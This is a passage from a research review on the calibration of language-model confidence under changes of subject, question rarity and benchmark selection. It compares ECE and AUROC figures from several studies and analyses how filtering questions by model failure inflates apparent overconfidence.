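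In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the newest image classifiers, especially those without the sliding filters used in Ovadia's networks, were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less under distribution shift. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the difference. Calibration under shift therefore depends partly on a model's design, so a figure from 2019 is weak evidence about a model built differently.

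Two other studies tested whether a model could learn to recognise its own likely errors. Kamath, Jia and Liang, in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), trained a system on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on a mixture of those and questions from five other sets. The system could decline to answer. When it used its own probabilities to decide, it could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. With a second model, trained to predict its errors from examples that included some unfamiliar questions, it could answer 56% at the same accuracy. Those unfamiliar questions did not have to come from the same source as the test questions.

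In their 2022 study, Kadavath and colleagues looked at P(True), which rates an answer, and also trained models to estimate from the question alone whether they would get it right. On new kinds of task, the question-only estimate still helped predict which questions the model could answer, but it was poorly calibrated.

All of these results predate the chatbots people use now or come from models that had not had their final training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect of that training by comparing six open models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, with their versions from before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, average ECE was 0.062 before instruction tuning and 0.193 after it, and it rose to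 0.220 when the tuned models also used the chat format. Accuracy improved by about 5 points over the same steps. These ECEs count the confidence in all four options, so they are not comparable with most others here. Desai and Durrett's good starting calibration is therefore no guide to a chatbot's, which is already worse before anyone changes the questions.

### Training on mathematics and testing on something else

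Recent work tries to repair this by rewarding models for stating their confidence accurately. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, did so at Cohere Labs with a model of 7 billion parameters and one of 30 billion. Each model states a confidence before reasoning, then reasons and answers, then states a second confidence. For each problem it produces several attempts, and the two confidences earn the rewards

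$$R_{\text{before}} = 1 - (p_{\text{before}} - \hat{p})^2, \qquad R_{\text{after}} = 1 - (p_{\text{after}} - c)^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts at that problem that were right and $c$ is 1 if this particular attempt was right and 0 if not. As with the Brier score, the model does best by stating the true chance. A separate reward for right answers keeps it from giving wrong answers with low confidence.

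All the training used 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 held-out problems and on three other sets: GPQA (graduate-level science questions with answer options), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions selected for difficulty). On mathematics, the 7-billion model's ECE for its second confidence was 0.028, compared with 0.208 for the starting model before any of this training. The ECE was higher on the other sets: 0.082 on TriviaQA (starting model 0.276), 0.093 on GPQA (0.419) and 0.296 on SimpleQA (0.720).

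The training helped on every question set, but it helped most on questions like those it used. ECE on SimpleQA was 3.5 times the mathematics figure before training and more than 10 times afterwards, so judging the model by mathematics alone would be more misleading after training than before. The 0.028 is also probably somewhat too low, because Finlay and colleagues chose which stage of training to report by its ECE and AUROC on the same 1,000 problems. The other three sets played no part in the choice.

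Both models answered about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Since the overconfidence gap can't exceed the ECE, the trained 7-billion model's mean confidence was at most 35%, which is much lower than the starting model's possible 77% but could still be seven times its accuracy. Its Brier score was 0.163, while a constant forecast of 5% would have scored 0.048. On GPQA, it was also slightly worse than a constant forecast of its own accuracy (0.246 against 0.236), though it was better on mathematics and TriviaQA. Nobody could make these constant forecasts in advance, because they require knowing the accuracy on the new questions.

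A baseline in the same experiment shows that a model can look calibrated without being able to assess itself. The baseline, a simplified version of the method that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Confidence Before Answering*, states its confidence only before it answers. At 30 billion parameters, its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, almost the best of all the methods, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

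| | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.828 | 0.614 | 0.621 | 0.049 |
| ECE | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| Constant confidence that fits both | 0.805 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.805 |

The last row is inferred from the other two, and its values for the four sets agree to within a tenth of a point. The model evidently gave a confidence of about 80% whatever the question. Its ECE on mathematics was so low because its accuracy there was close to 80%.

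Two methods can also be similarly calibrated on familiar questions and very differently calibrated on unfamiliar ones. Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, so that the target for the first confidence was the single attempt and the target for the second was the share of right attempts. At 7 billion parameters, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE than the original on mathematics (0.024 against 0.028) but a much higher one on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296). A developer who chose between them by their ECE on mathematics would have picked the version that was worse calibrated on SimpleQA.

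Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, training on mathematics and testing on programming and on factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. One method they compared was a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal state for a question and predicts whether it will answer correctly. For the largest model, the probe's ECE was 0.12 on mathematics, 0.21 on factual questions and 0.71 on programming, and its AUROC was 0.84, 0.64 and 0.62 respectively. A separate small language model, trained to make the same prediction from the question's text, ranked questions no better, with an AUROC of 0.83, 0.61 and 0.55.

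On the programming problems, the probe was mostly underconfident, which is the opposite of the usual error. The model solved 77% of the problems, so overconfidence could account for at most 23 points of the 71-point error, and the rest must be underconfidence. The probe's Brier score of 0.68 is about what it would get by giving every problem a 6% chance of being solved. A probe fitted on one subject can therefore be badly overconfident or underconfident on another.

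Li and colleagues' own method, which trains the model to state its confidence before answering, transferred better. At 7 billion parameters, it had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, 0.16 on programming and 0.26 on factual questions, and its AUROC stayed near 0.7 throughout. The 3-billion model, by contrast, did worse on programming (0.28) than on facts (0.14). The smallest model had an ECE of 0.09 on all three but answered only 19% of the factual questions correctly. Li and colleagues warn that some of their mathematics tests are small and that the figures vary with the training run.

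### Recalibration in another language or subject

Developers can also recalibrate a model using signals other than labels. Zollo and colleagues used agreement between a model's repeated answers, but their method lost much of its benefit when they fitted it on one question set and tested it on another. Changing the language reduced the benefit less. They split a collection of mathematics problems in eight languages into language groups, such as Romance and non-Romance, then fitted the method on one group and tested it on the other. Average ECE across the eight experiments was 0.135 for raw token probabilities and 0.081 after recalibration.

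They also tried a version that first learns a new confidence score from the model's internal state and then recalibrates it. This version did slightly worse than the simple one when the practice and test questions matched, but better under every kind of shift. After a change of question set, its ECE on mathematics was 0.095, compared with 0.140 for the simple version. On factual questions the figures were 0.157 and 0.180. As with the swapped targets, the ranking on familiar questions did not predict the ranking on unfamiliar ones.

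Another option is to sample 100 answers to each new question and use the share that agree with the system's answer as its confidence. This needs no practice questions, so none can go out of date, and average ECE with and without a shift differed by no more than 0.005. ECE was still about 0.04 on mathematics and 0.14 on factual questions, because a model can repeat a false belief as consistently as a true one. Sampling 100 answers per question also takes a lot of computation.

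### The pairs side by side

The table gives the measurements before and after each change. When a study reports several models, it shows the largest or the one with the most complete figures. The pairs from Zollo and colleagues come from two separate averages, but the unadjusted token probabilities barely differ between them, so the comparison is fair enough.

| Study | Model and source of confidence | Change of questions | ECE | AUROC |
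|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and colleagues | 7 billion, stated, before calibration training | Mathematics → GPQA | 0.208 → 0.419 | 0.644 → 0.584 |
| | | Mathematics → TriviaQA | 0.208 → 0.276 | 0.644 → 0.763 |
| | | Mathematics → SimpleQA | 0.208 → 0.720 | 0.644 → 0.592 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 7 billion, stated, after training | Mathematics → GPQA | 0.028 → 0.093 | 0.806 → 0.585 |
| | | Mathematics → TriviaQA | 0.028 → 0.082 | 0.806 → 0.809 |
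| | | Mathematics → SimpleQA | 0.028 → 0.296 | 0.806 → 0.669 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30 billion, stated, after training | Mathematics → GPQA | 0.022 → 0.025 | 0.797 → 0.731 |
| | | Mathematics → TriviaQA | 0.022 → 0.111 | 0.797 → 0.857 |
| | | Mathematics → SimpleQA | 0.022 → 0.399 | 0.797 → 0.673 |
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion, probe | Mathematics → programming | 0.12 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
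| | | Mathematics → facts | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.84 → 0.64 |
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion, stated, after training | Mathematics → programming | 0.10 → 0.16 | 0.71 → 0.72 |
| | | Mathematics → facts | 0.10 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.69 |
| Zollo and colleagues | Several, recalibrated token probabilities | One mathematics set → another | 0.045 → 0.140 | not given |
| | | One factual set → another | 0.094 → 0.180 | not given |
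| Zollo and colleagues | Several, learned score | One mathematics set → another | 0.046 → 0.095 | not given |
| | | One factual set → another | 0.119 → 0.157 | not given |
| She and colleagues | 32 billion, token probabilities | Medical licensing exam → specialist questions | not given | 0.781 → 0.506 |

ECE rose in all 17 pairs with an ECE value, by between 0.003 and 0.59. The smallest rise was for the larger of Finlay and colleagues' models, which was almost as well calibrated on graduate-level science as on the mathematics it had trained on, although its accuracy fell from 82% to 58%. A change of subject therefore doesn't always make calibration much worse. AUROC rose in 4 of the 14 pairs with an AUROC value and fell in the other 10.

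Because the model is the same on both sides of each arrow, the change of questions must have caused the difference. This is the advantage of these experiments over simply observing that a chatbot does badly on certain topics. But a new question set usually differs from the old one in several ways. Finlay and colleagues' mathematics problems ask for a number, GPQA offers lettered options, and a language model grades the SimpleQA answers. The medical exam has four options per question and the specialist test has ten. The rise from 0.028 to 0.296 therefore can't be attributed to rare facts alone. Ovadia's distortions and Zollo's languages isolate a single factor much better, but blurred photographs are very different from the questions people ask chatbots.

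Such an experiment also cannot show how large a shift users produce, because the researchers chose the size of the shift they tested. The trained 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.082 on TriviaQA and 0.296 on SimpleQA. If 90% of users' questions were like TriviaQA and 10% like SimpleQA, its ECE on that mixture would be at most 0.103. With an even split, it could reach 0.189. Only records of real conversations could show the actual shares.

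### Whether the ranking survives

A defender of confidence scores can argue that even if the levels are wrong, the ranking of answers holds up. If a model still gives more confidence to the answers it gets right, a modest number of graded answers to new questions is enough to recalibrate its scores. She et al. attribute a version of this claim to a 2026 paper by Hu et al. on rank-preserving calibration, which found that relative rankings were more stable under distribution shift than absolute confidence.

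The table partly supports the reply. On TriviaQA, AUROC held steady or rose for all three of Finlay and colleagues' models. On SimpleQA it stayed near 0.67 after training, even though the ECE was 0.30 or 0.40. Confidence therefore still ranked answers to some degree, and a developer with labels could correct much of the calibration error. On GPQA the smaller model's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.59, which leaves little ranking for recalibration to use.

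In the medical study by She and colleagues, the model's confidence no longer ranked right answers above wrong ones on specialist questions. AUROC fell to about chance, though the same model had reached 0.891 on a broader set of health and biology questions. They compared five measures of confidence on a sample of 200 specialist questions, and the AUROCs ran from 0.390 to 0.522. The measures were the top option's probability, its lead over the second, the spread across all options, agreement between five sampled answers, and a rating that the model stated itself.

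The paper reports both 0.506 and 0.45 for the same signal on the specialist set. With 74 right answers among 500, chance would move an AUROC by about 0.04 either way, so both values are compatible with confidence that carries no information. Values of 0.39 on 200 questions are at the edge of what chance would produce, so She and colleagues go too far in calling the signal "anti-predictive" on that basis.

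Part of the collapse may come from guessing. The model's accuracy of 14.8% was not far above the 10% expected from choosing at random among ten options. In the simplest account, it could answer about 5% of the questions and guessed the rest, so nearly two thirds of its right answers were luck. Confidence can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the AUROC would be only about 0.68 even if the model were always more confident on the questions it could answer than on those it guessed. The actual AUROC was well below that.

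Guessing explains much less for stronger models. She and colleagues repeated the test on five of them, using stated confidence and 200 questions from each set:

| Model | Accuracy: licensing exam → specialist | AUROC: licensing exam → specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% → 57.5% | 0.869 → 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% → 45.0% | 0.842 → 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% → 31.0% | 0.815 → 0.532 |
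| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% → 41.0% | 0.542 → 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% → 30.5% | 0.461 → 0.493 |

By the same simple account, Qwen3.7-Plus could answer more than half of the specialist questions without guessing, and confidence that perfectly separated those questions from the guesses would give an AUROC of about 0.96. Its actual AUROC was 0.614. The three models whose confidence ranked answers well on the exam all lost most of that ability on the specialist questions. Confidence from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 was already near chance on the exam and could not get much worse, so She and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the effect replicates across all five models. DeepSeek also got only 8 of the 200 exam questions wrong, which makes its exam AUROC very uncertain.

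She and colleagues designed their system to look up medical documents only when the model is unsure. Looking them up raised accuracy by 11.2 points on the specialist questions and 2.4 on the licensing exam. But on the specialist questions, the best threshold they found made the system look documents up every time, because the model's confidence didn't indicate where it needed help. For the same reason, a user who disputes a specialist answer can learn little from the model's confidence about whether the answer is right.

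### When the answer is the model's own

Besides changing the questions, a dispute puts the model's own answer under discussion, and that answer appears in the conversation as the model's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this matters by showing a model a question with a possible answer and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. They measured confidence by P(True), by a stated percentage and by phrases from "very low" to "very high".

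On MMLU, presenting the answer as the model's own raised average confidence by 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. ECE rose by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points respectively. The increase in confidence varied widely between models. Stated percentages rose by only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but by 35 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, confidence rose by 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the three measures, in the same order.

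The setup only resembles a dispute. On MMLU the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn, so most of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen. The percentage question also asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, and that difference in wording may explain some of the effect. But the effect was still 7.5 to 19.6 points on free-form questions and 10.1 to 19.5 points on grade-school mathematics. It was smallest on average on TruthfulQA, the set built on common misconceptions.

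An 18-point rise in a model's confidence is enough to change what it should do after an objection. In the report's first example of an objection, an answer's chance of being right fell from 60% to 33%, low enough for the model to back down or check. If the model starts at 78% because the answer is its own, the same calculation gives 54%, and the model would keep the answer.

As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest showing the model its answer as if the user had written it, then asking for a confidence. This needs no retraining and lowered ECE by the amounts given above. It also affects the wrong answers a user would most want withdrawn, since the models gave some wrong answers up to 60% confidence when the answers appeared as the models' own but almost none when they came from the user.

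## Rare facts and questions written to be hard

When researchers moved a model from mathematics to short factual questions, they changed the subject, the answer format and the rarity of the facts at once. Rarity is easier to study on its own, because researchers can estimate how well known a film or basketball player is and compare a model's confidence with its accuracy at different levels of fame.

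### Accuracy on little-known subjects

Two studies from 2022 found that accuracy falls as subjects become less well known. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues tested models on PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying popularity. For almost every type of relation, such as a person's nationality, models were more accurate about more popular subjects. Larger models did better overall, but most of the improvement came from questions about popular subjects.

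Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned the same people, places or things as a question and its answer, and found that accuracy depended on this count. They estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to perform competitively on questions with few supporting documents. Letting a model look up documents reduced the problem.

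Those models are long out of date, but the direction of the result is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's argument about facts that appear only once in the training data. Both concern errors, and neither shows whether models are calibrated on rare facts.

Popularity is also only part of what makes a fact rare. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), distinguishes rarity by language, culture, specialist field and date. The studies that measure confidence have mostly used well-known and little-known names, usually in English.

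### Confidence on little-known subjects

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) measured confidence as well as accuracy. They used facts from Wikidata to ask six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, and an entity's popularity as the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on it. The films were the most popular and the players the least.

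| Model | Films: accuracy | Films: confidence | Songs: accuracy | Songs: confidence | Players: accuracy | Players: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.5% | 90.4% | 36.4% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 40.1% | 81.7% | 25.5% | 77.7% | 9.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.2% | 98.6% | 71.9% | 94.7% | 35.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0% | 75.4% | 11.7% | 78.8% | 4.2% | 78.6% |
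| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.9% | 87.7% | 24.7% | 86.5% | 7.4% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.7% | 87.7% | 18.5% | 84.4% | 7.8% | 79.7% |

Average accuracy across the six models fell from 53% on films to 13% on players, while average confidence fell from 87% to 76%. The overconfidence gap therefore grew from 34 points to 63. Llama 3 8B's confidence fell the most, by 30 points, but its accuracy fell by 58. Qwen2.5 7B became slightly more confident as its accuracy fell from 21% to 4%.

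Part of the high confidence comes from Ni and colleagues averaging the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If a name has three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 1 and 1, the average is 0.73, although the model gave the whole name a probability of only 0.2. Later tokens of a name are often almost certain once the first ones are in place, so averaging inflates confidence and probably hides some of the drop in confidence. Average ECE was 0.356 with this method and 0.150 when they measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers.

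The three sets also differ in ways other than the popularity of their subjects. Birthplaces are usually cities, which are better known than film directors, and a player's Wikipedia page may mention the birthplace only once. The table shows that confidence did not follow accuracy across the three kinds of question, but linking this to popularity requires comparing answers within each set.

### Wrong answers that are well known

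Within each set, Ni and colleagues correlated confidence with three measures: the popularity of the question's subject, the popularity of the model's answer, and the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both. They ranked the answers on each measure and held the other two constant. Among wrong answers, confidence rose with the number of shared documents, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.50 on films and from 0.14 to 0.66 on songs. In the Qwen2.5 family, the correlations were no weaker at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

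A model that names a film's producer as its director may be quite confident, partly because the film and the producer are often mentioned together. A user who objects would still be right. For basketball players, the correlation between confidence and the number of documents mentioning both the player and the city was close to zero in all three models analysed. Few documents mention both, so that number varied little.

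Ni and colleagues also report that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones, but the evidence is uneven. On basketball players, the five open models named a better-known city than the correct one in 69% to 79% of their errors. On films and songs the share was 44% to 64%, and picking names at random would give about half. GPT-3.5's wrong answers about films were more obscure than the correct ones, with a median of 5 linked pages compared with 21.

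Its errors on basketball players look more like guesses of famous cities. The median wrong city had 186 linked pages, while the median correct one had 75. The model also kept naming the same cities, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. This fits an explanation in the survey by Badhe and colleagues that, in training, a model can often reduce its error on a rare fact more by predicting a common continuation than by predicting the true one.

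### Recommendations from a catalogue

More recent models show a similar pattern on a different task. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, gave four models the last 30 films, toys or businesses that a user had interacted with. Each model recommended ten more and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. A recommendation counted as right if the item existed in the catalogue, which held 62,423 films for MovieLens, 150,346 businesses for Yelp and 890,874 toys and games for Amazon.

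Mean confidence was between 67% and 86% across the twelve combinations of model and catalogue, while the share of recommended items that existed ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. Because each model's confidence was roughly the same for every catalogue, all four were underconfident on films, where nearly every title was real, and overconfident on toys, by 24 to 43 points.

Ravikumar then grouped users by the popularity of the next item each had chosen, which the models had not seen. The table gives the ECE for users whose next item was common and users whose next item was rare. It leaves out films because too few users were in the rare group.

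| Model | Yelp: items not in catalogue | Yelp: ECE, common → rare | Amazon: items not in catalogue | Amazon: ECE, common → rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 11.6% | 0.066 → 0.098 | 49.3% | 0.342 → 0.588 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.9% | 0.120 → 0.112 | 53.6% | 0.331 → 0.496 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.7% | 0.182 → 0.224 | 61.0% | 0.418 → 0.571 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.4% | 0.185 → 0.193 | 50.6% | 0.238 → 0.349 |

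On Amazon, the share of Mistral's recommendations that existed fell from 52.1% for the common group to 28.2% for the rare one, and Claude's fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. Ravikumar gives hit rates for only these two models and reports that mean confidence barely changed. The ECEs are consistent with this. If each one equals the overconfidence gap, as in most of the twelve combinations, Mistral's confidence went from about 86% to 87% and Claude's from about 74% to 75%.

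Judging by the overall hit rates, the rare group made up only about 6% of the Amazon recommendations, or roughly 18 users per model, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. The larger contrast between catalogues is based on about 300 users for each catalogue.

Checking whether a recommended item exists was also difficult. In a sample of Amazon recommendations, a common text-matching rule found 93.8% in the catalogue, but Ravikumar found 48.9% when he checked by hand. He used a language model as the judge instead of the rule. The model misjudged 22% of the Amazon items, but it wrongly accepted about as many as it wrongly rejected.

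Ravikumar thinks the models were rating how good a recommendation was, not whether the item existed, and his results with another prompt support him. When he asked about the catalogue explicitly, Llama's confidence on Yelp rose from 75.4% to 85.6% and Claude's fell from 67.2% to 53.0%, although the hit rate rose for both. So when a user doubts that an item exists, the confidence they see may be about its quality instead. Discarding the least confident recommendations also did little to remove nonexistent items. It never cut their share by more than 1.65 points, and in 18 of 48 tests it raised the share.

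### SimpleQA

Ni and Ravikumar chose their questions without regard to whether models could answer them. Benchmark designers usually want hard questions, and they commonly get them by discarding the ones that current models answer correctly.

OpenAI's SimpleQA is the best-known set of short factual questions written to be hard. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's trainers wrote its 4,326 questions. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time and was available by the end of 2023. A second trainer answered each question independently, and the question stayed only if the two agreed. While writing, trainers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of the four was wrong, they had to write a new question.

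Wei and colleagues tested calibration on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini. They first asked each model for its best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100%. More confident answers were more often right, but accuracy was well below stated confidence for every model. They then asked each question 100 times and used the share of responses giving the most common answer as the model's confidence. This measure was better calibrated, and for o1-preview it roughly matched accuracy. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones on both measures. The results were published as curves, with no expected calibration error (ECE).

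Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) note in *SimpleQA Verified* that most of the filtered questions also concern niche knowledge, and that 119 ask for the founding date of a Colombian municipality. Their cleaned version has 1,000 questions. It removes near-duplicates, corrects or drops disputed answers, balances the topics and accepts a range for many numbers. Haas and colleagues report accuracy and abstention but no calibration curves.

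### Choosing questions by failure

A set of questions chosen because models failed them makes models look overconfident, even if they were calibrated on the questions the writers started with. Suppose a model answers 1,000 draft questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If the writers are three times as likely to keep a question it got wrong as one it got right, its accuracy on the finished set is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 3), or 57%. The model is overconfident by 23 points on that set, although neither the model nor its answers have changed. The same arithmetic applies when users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones.

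The size of this effect depends on whether the model repeats its mistakes. If it gets a question right in 80% of attempts, the question has a 59% chance of producing at least one error in four attempts and staying in the set. A later attempt will still be right 80% of the time, so selection creates no overconfidence. If the model has learned a falsehood and always gives the same wrong answer, the question always stays in the set and later attempts are wrong too. Selection also affects other models that make the same mistakes.

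To check whether their questions were hard only for OpenAI's models, Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models, which they had not used to filter the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, so the questions are evidently hard in general. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the filter may still have selected for mistakes they share. Wei and colleagues don't report how many drafts trainers discarded, which one would need to know to correct the calibration curves.

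The last step in building SimpleQA Verified is a small example of how removing easy questions lowers a model's score. Haas and colleagues had 1,073 clean questions and removed the 73 easiest, which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6, about the fall to expect if it had answered all 73 correctly. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, so it is close to plain accuracy for a model that nearly always answers.

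The filter also seems to have lowered the scores of models closely related to those that did the screening. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the verified set than on the original, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. Most models from other lines gained between half a point and 3 points. Part of the apparent difficulty is therefore specific to the models that did the screening, though topic balancing and the other changes may have contributed.

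Ni and colleagues selected answers in the opposite direction. For their main results, they discarded answers at random from sets with very high or very low accuracy until half were right. Most of those sets had too many wrong answers, so this mainly removed mistakes. Average ECE was 0.513 on the original sets and 0.356 on the balanced ones. The models and their confidence were the same, so the 16-point difference came only from selecting answers by correctness.

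However, selection cannot explain everything about SimpleQA. A calibrated model should be less confident on questions chosen because it got them wrong, since its less confident answers are wrong more often. If it answers half its questions at 95% confidence and half at 50%, its mean confidence is 72.5% overall but 54% on the questions it gets wrong.

The larger model that Finlay and colleagues tested did the opposite. Before any calibration training, it was more confident on SimpleQA, where it was almost always wrong, than on TriviaQA. It was right on 52.6% of TriviaQA questions with an ECE of 0.298, so its mean confidence there was at most 82%. On SimpleQA it was right 3.6% of the time with an ECE of 0.887. Underconfidence can account for very little of that ECE because there were so few right answers, so mean confidence must have been between 85% and 92%.

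Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct mathematics made this worse, raising ECE on SimpleQA to 0.942. That is close to the maximum possible at the model's accuracy of 5%, so the model was almost certain of nearly every answer. Finlay and colleagues warn that so few right answers make comparisons between methods on SimpleQA unreliable. This applies most to AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

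To test models' memory, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) collected questions that reflect the interests of many users, with answers supported by Wikipedia. It then kept only the questions that remained difficult for models. The benchmark is useful for comparing models on facts they should have learned, but because of this filter its error rates are weak evidence of how often the same users would get a wrong answer.

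### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions from dozens of academic fields. Its organisers tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer, so selection by failure applies here too. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes how they prompted each model for its reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and used another model to check the answer. They summarised calibration with the root mean square (RMS) calibration error:

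$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2}$$

This is the square root of the reliability term in the Brier score, and it gives large errors more weight than ECE does. In the report's first worked example, with three bins and an ECE of 0.11, it would be 0.118.

At launch, in January 2025, every model had low accuracy and high calibration error. That September, Kalai and colleagues observed that most models still had calibration errors above 70%. If a model is right 10% of the time and equally confident in every answer, a calibration error of 70% means it is about 80% confident in each one.

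As in Yang and colleagues' toy case, the calibration error will fall as accuracy on the exam rises, even if the models learn nothing about their own limits. So comparing models released at different times requires both their mean confidence and their calibration error.

Kalai and colleagues also object to treating calibration error as a hallucination rate, which *Humanity's Last Exam* loosely does. A model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, while one that was always right and reported 0% would have an error of 100%.

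Some of the exam's answers are wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, reports that flawed questions bias both accuracy and calibration figures. FutureHouse, a research organisation, announced in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. If a right answer earns no credit on 30% of questions, a model that is truly right 10% of the time scores 7%, which makes its confidence look 3 points too high. That can't explain most of a 70-point error. The effect grows as models improve, and a model that is right half the time would lose 15 points.

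Such flaws become more common when writers keep only the questions that models fail. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong answer key and that models answer 90% of the others correctly. The writers then keep all 30 flawed questions and 97 sound ones, so the flawed share rises from 3% of the drafts to 24% of the test. When a confident model disagrees with the answer key, this is weaker evidence against the model on such a test than on an ordinary one.

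### Declining to answer

Another way for a model to show low confidence is to abstain. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including those in which the model declined to answer:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{all responses that were not correct}}$$

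The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the two most accurate models when the benchmark launched in November 2025 were Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Both were right on 39% of questions. Their hallucination rates, 64% and 81%, apply to the other 61%, so Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. When the models committed to an answer, Grok 4 was right about half the time and GPT-5 about 44% of the time.

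The same rate can be worked out for SimpleQA Verified from the figures Haas and colleagues report. The last two columns are calculated and rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong, as a share of all not right | Right, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 98% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 89% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 95% | 35% |
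| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 20% | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 28% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 66.1% | 24% | 37% |

These models, from 2025 and without web search, differ greatly in how often they abstain, so developers evidently have considerable control over abstention. Badhe and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to hedge on obscure questions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o rarely hedged.

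Claude Opus 4 had a hallucination rate less than a quarter of GPT-5's, but both models were right on 54% of the questions they attempted. Accuracy on attempted questions matters for disputes because users can only object to an answer the model has given. If users object twice as often to wrong answers as to right ones, 37% of the disputed answers would be right for either model.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model can recognise its mistakes. A model that answers every question and gets 40% right has a rate of 100%. If it starts declining half the questions at random, it will get 20% right, get 30% wrong and decline 50%. Its rate falls to 37.5% (30 out of the 80 in every 100 questions that it doesn't get right), although it is no better at recognising its mistakes and its answers are still right only 40% of the time. *AA-Omniscience* describes models with low rates as having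 "effective calibration", which is more than the rate can show.

Haas and colleagues also found that accuracy on their questions was nearly perfect when models could use tools such as web search. For a fact that is rare but available online, looking it up may help more than improving the model's confidence.

### Adjusting confidence by popularity

If models are too confident about little-known subjects, a developer could lower their confidence in answers about those subjects. Ni and colleagues did this by training a small neural network on graded answers to correct a model's confidence, using that confidence and the popularity measures as inputs. With all three measures, average ECE over their 18 pairings of model and question set fell from 0.356 to 0.050, and mean confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

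Almost all of the improvement in calibration came from fitting to graded answers on questions of the same kind. The same network without any popularity measure reached an ECE of 0.052. Isotonic regression, an ordinary recalibration method that fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy, reached 0.038.

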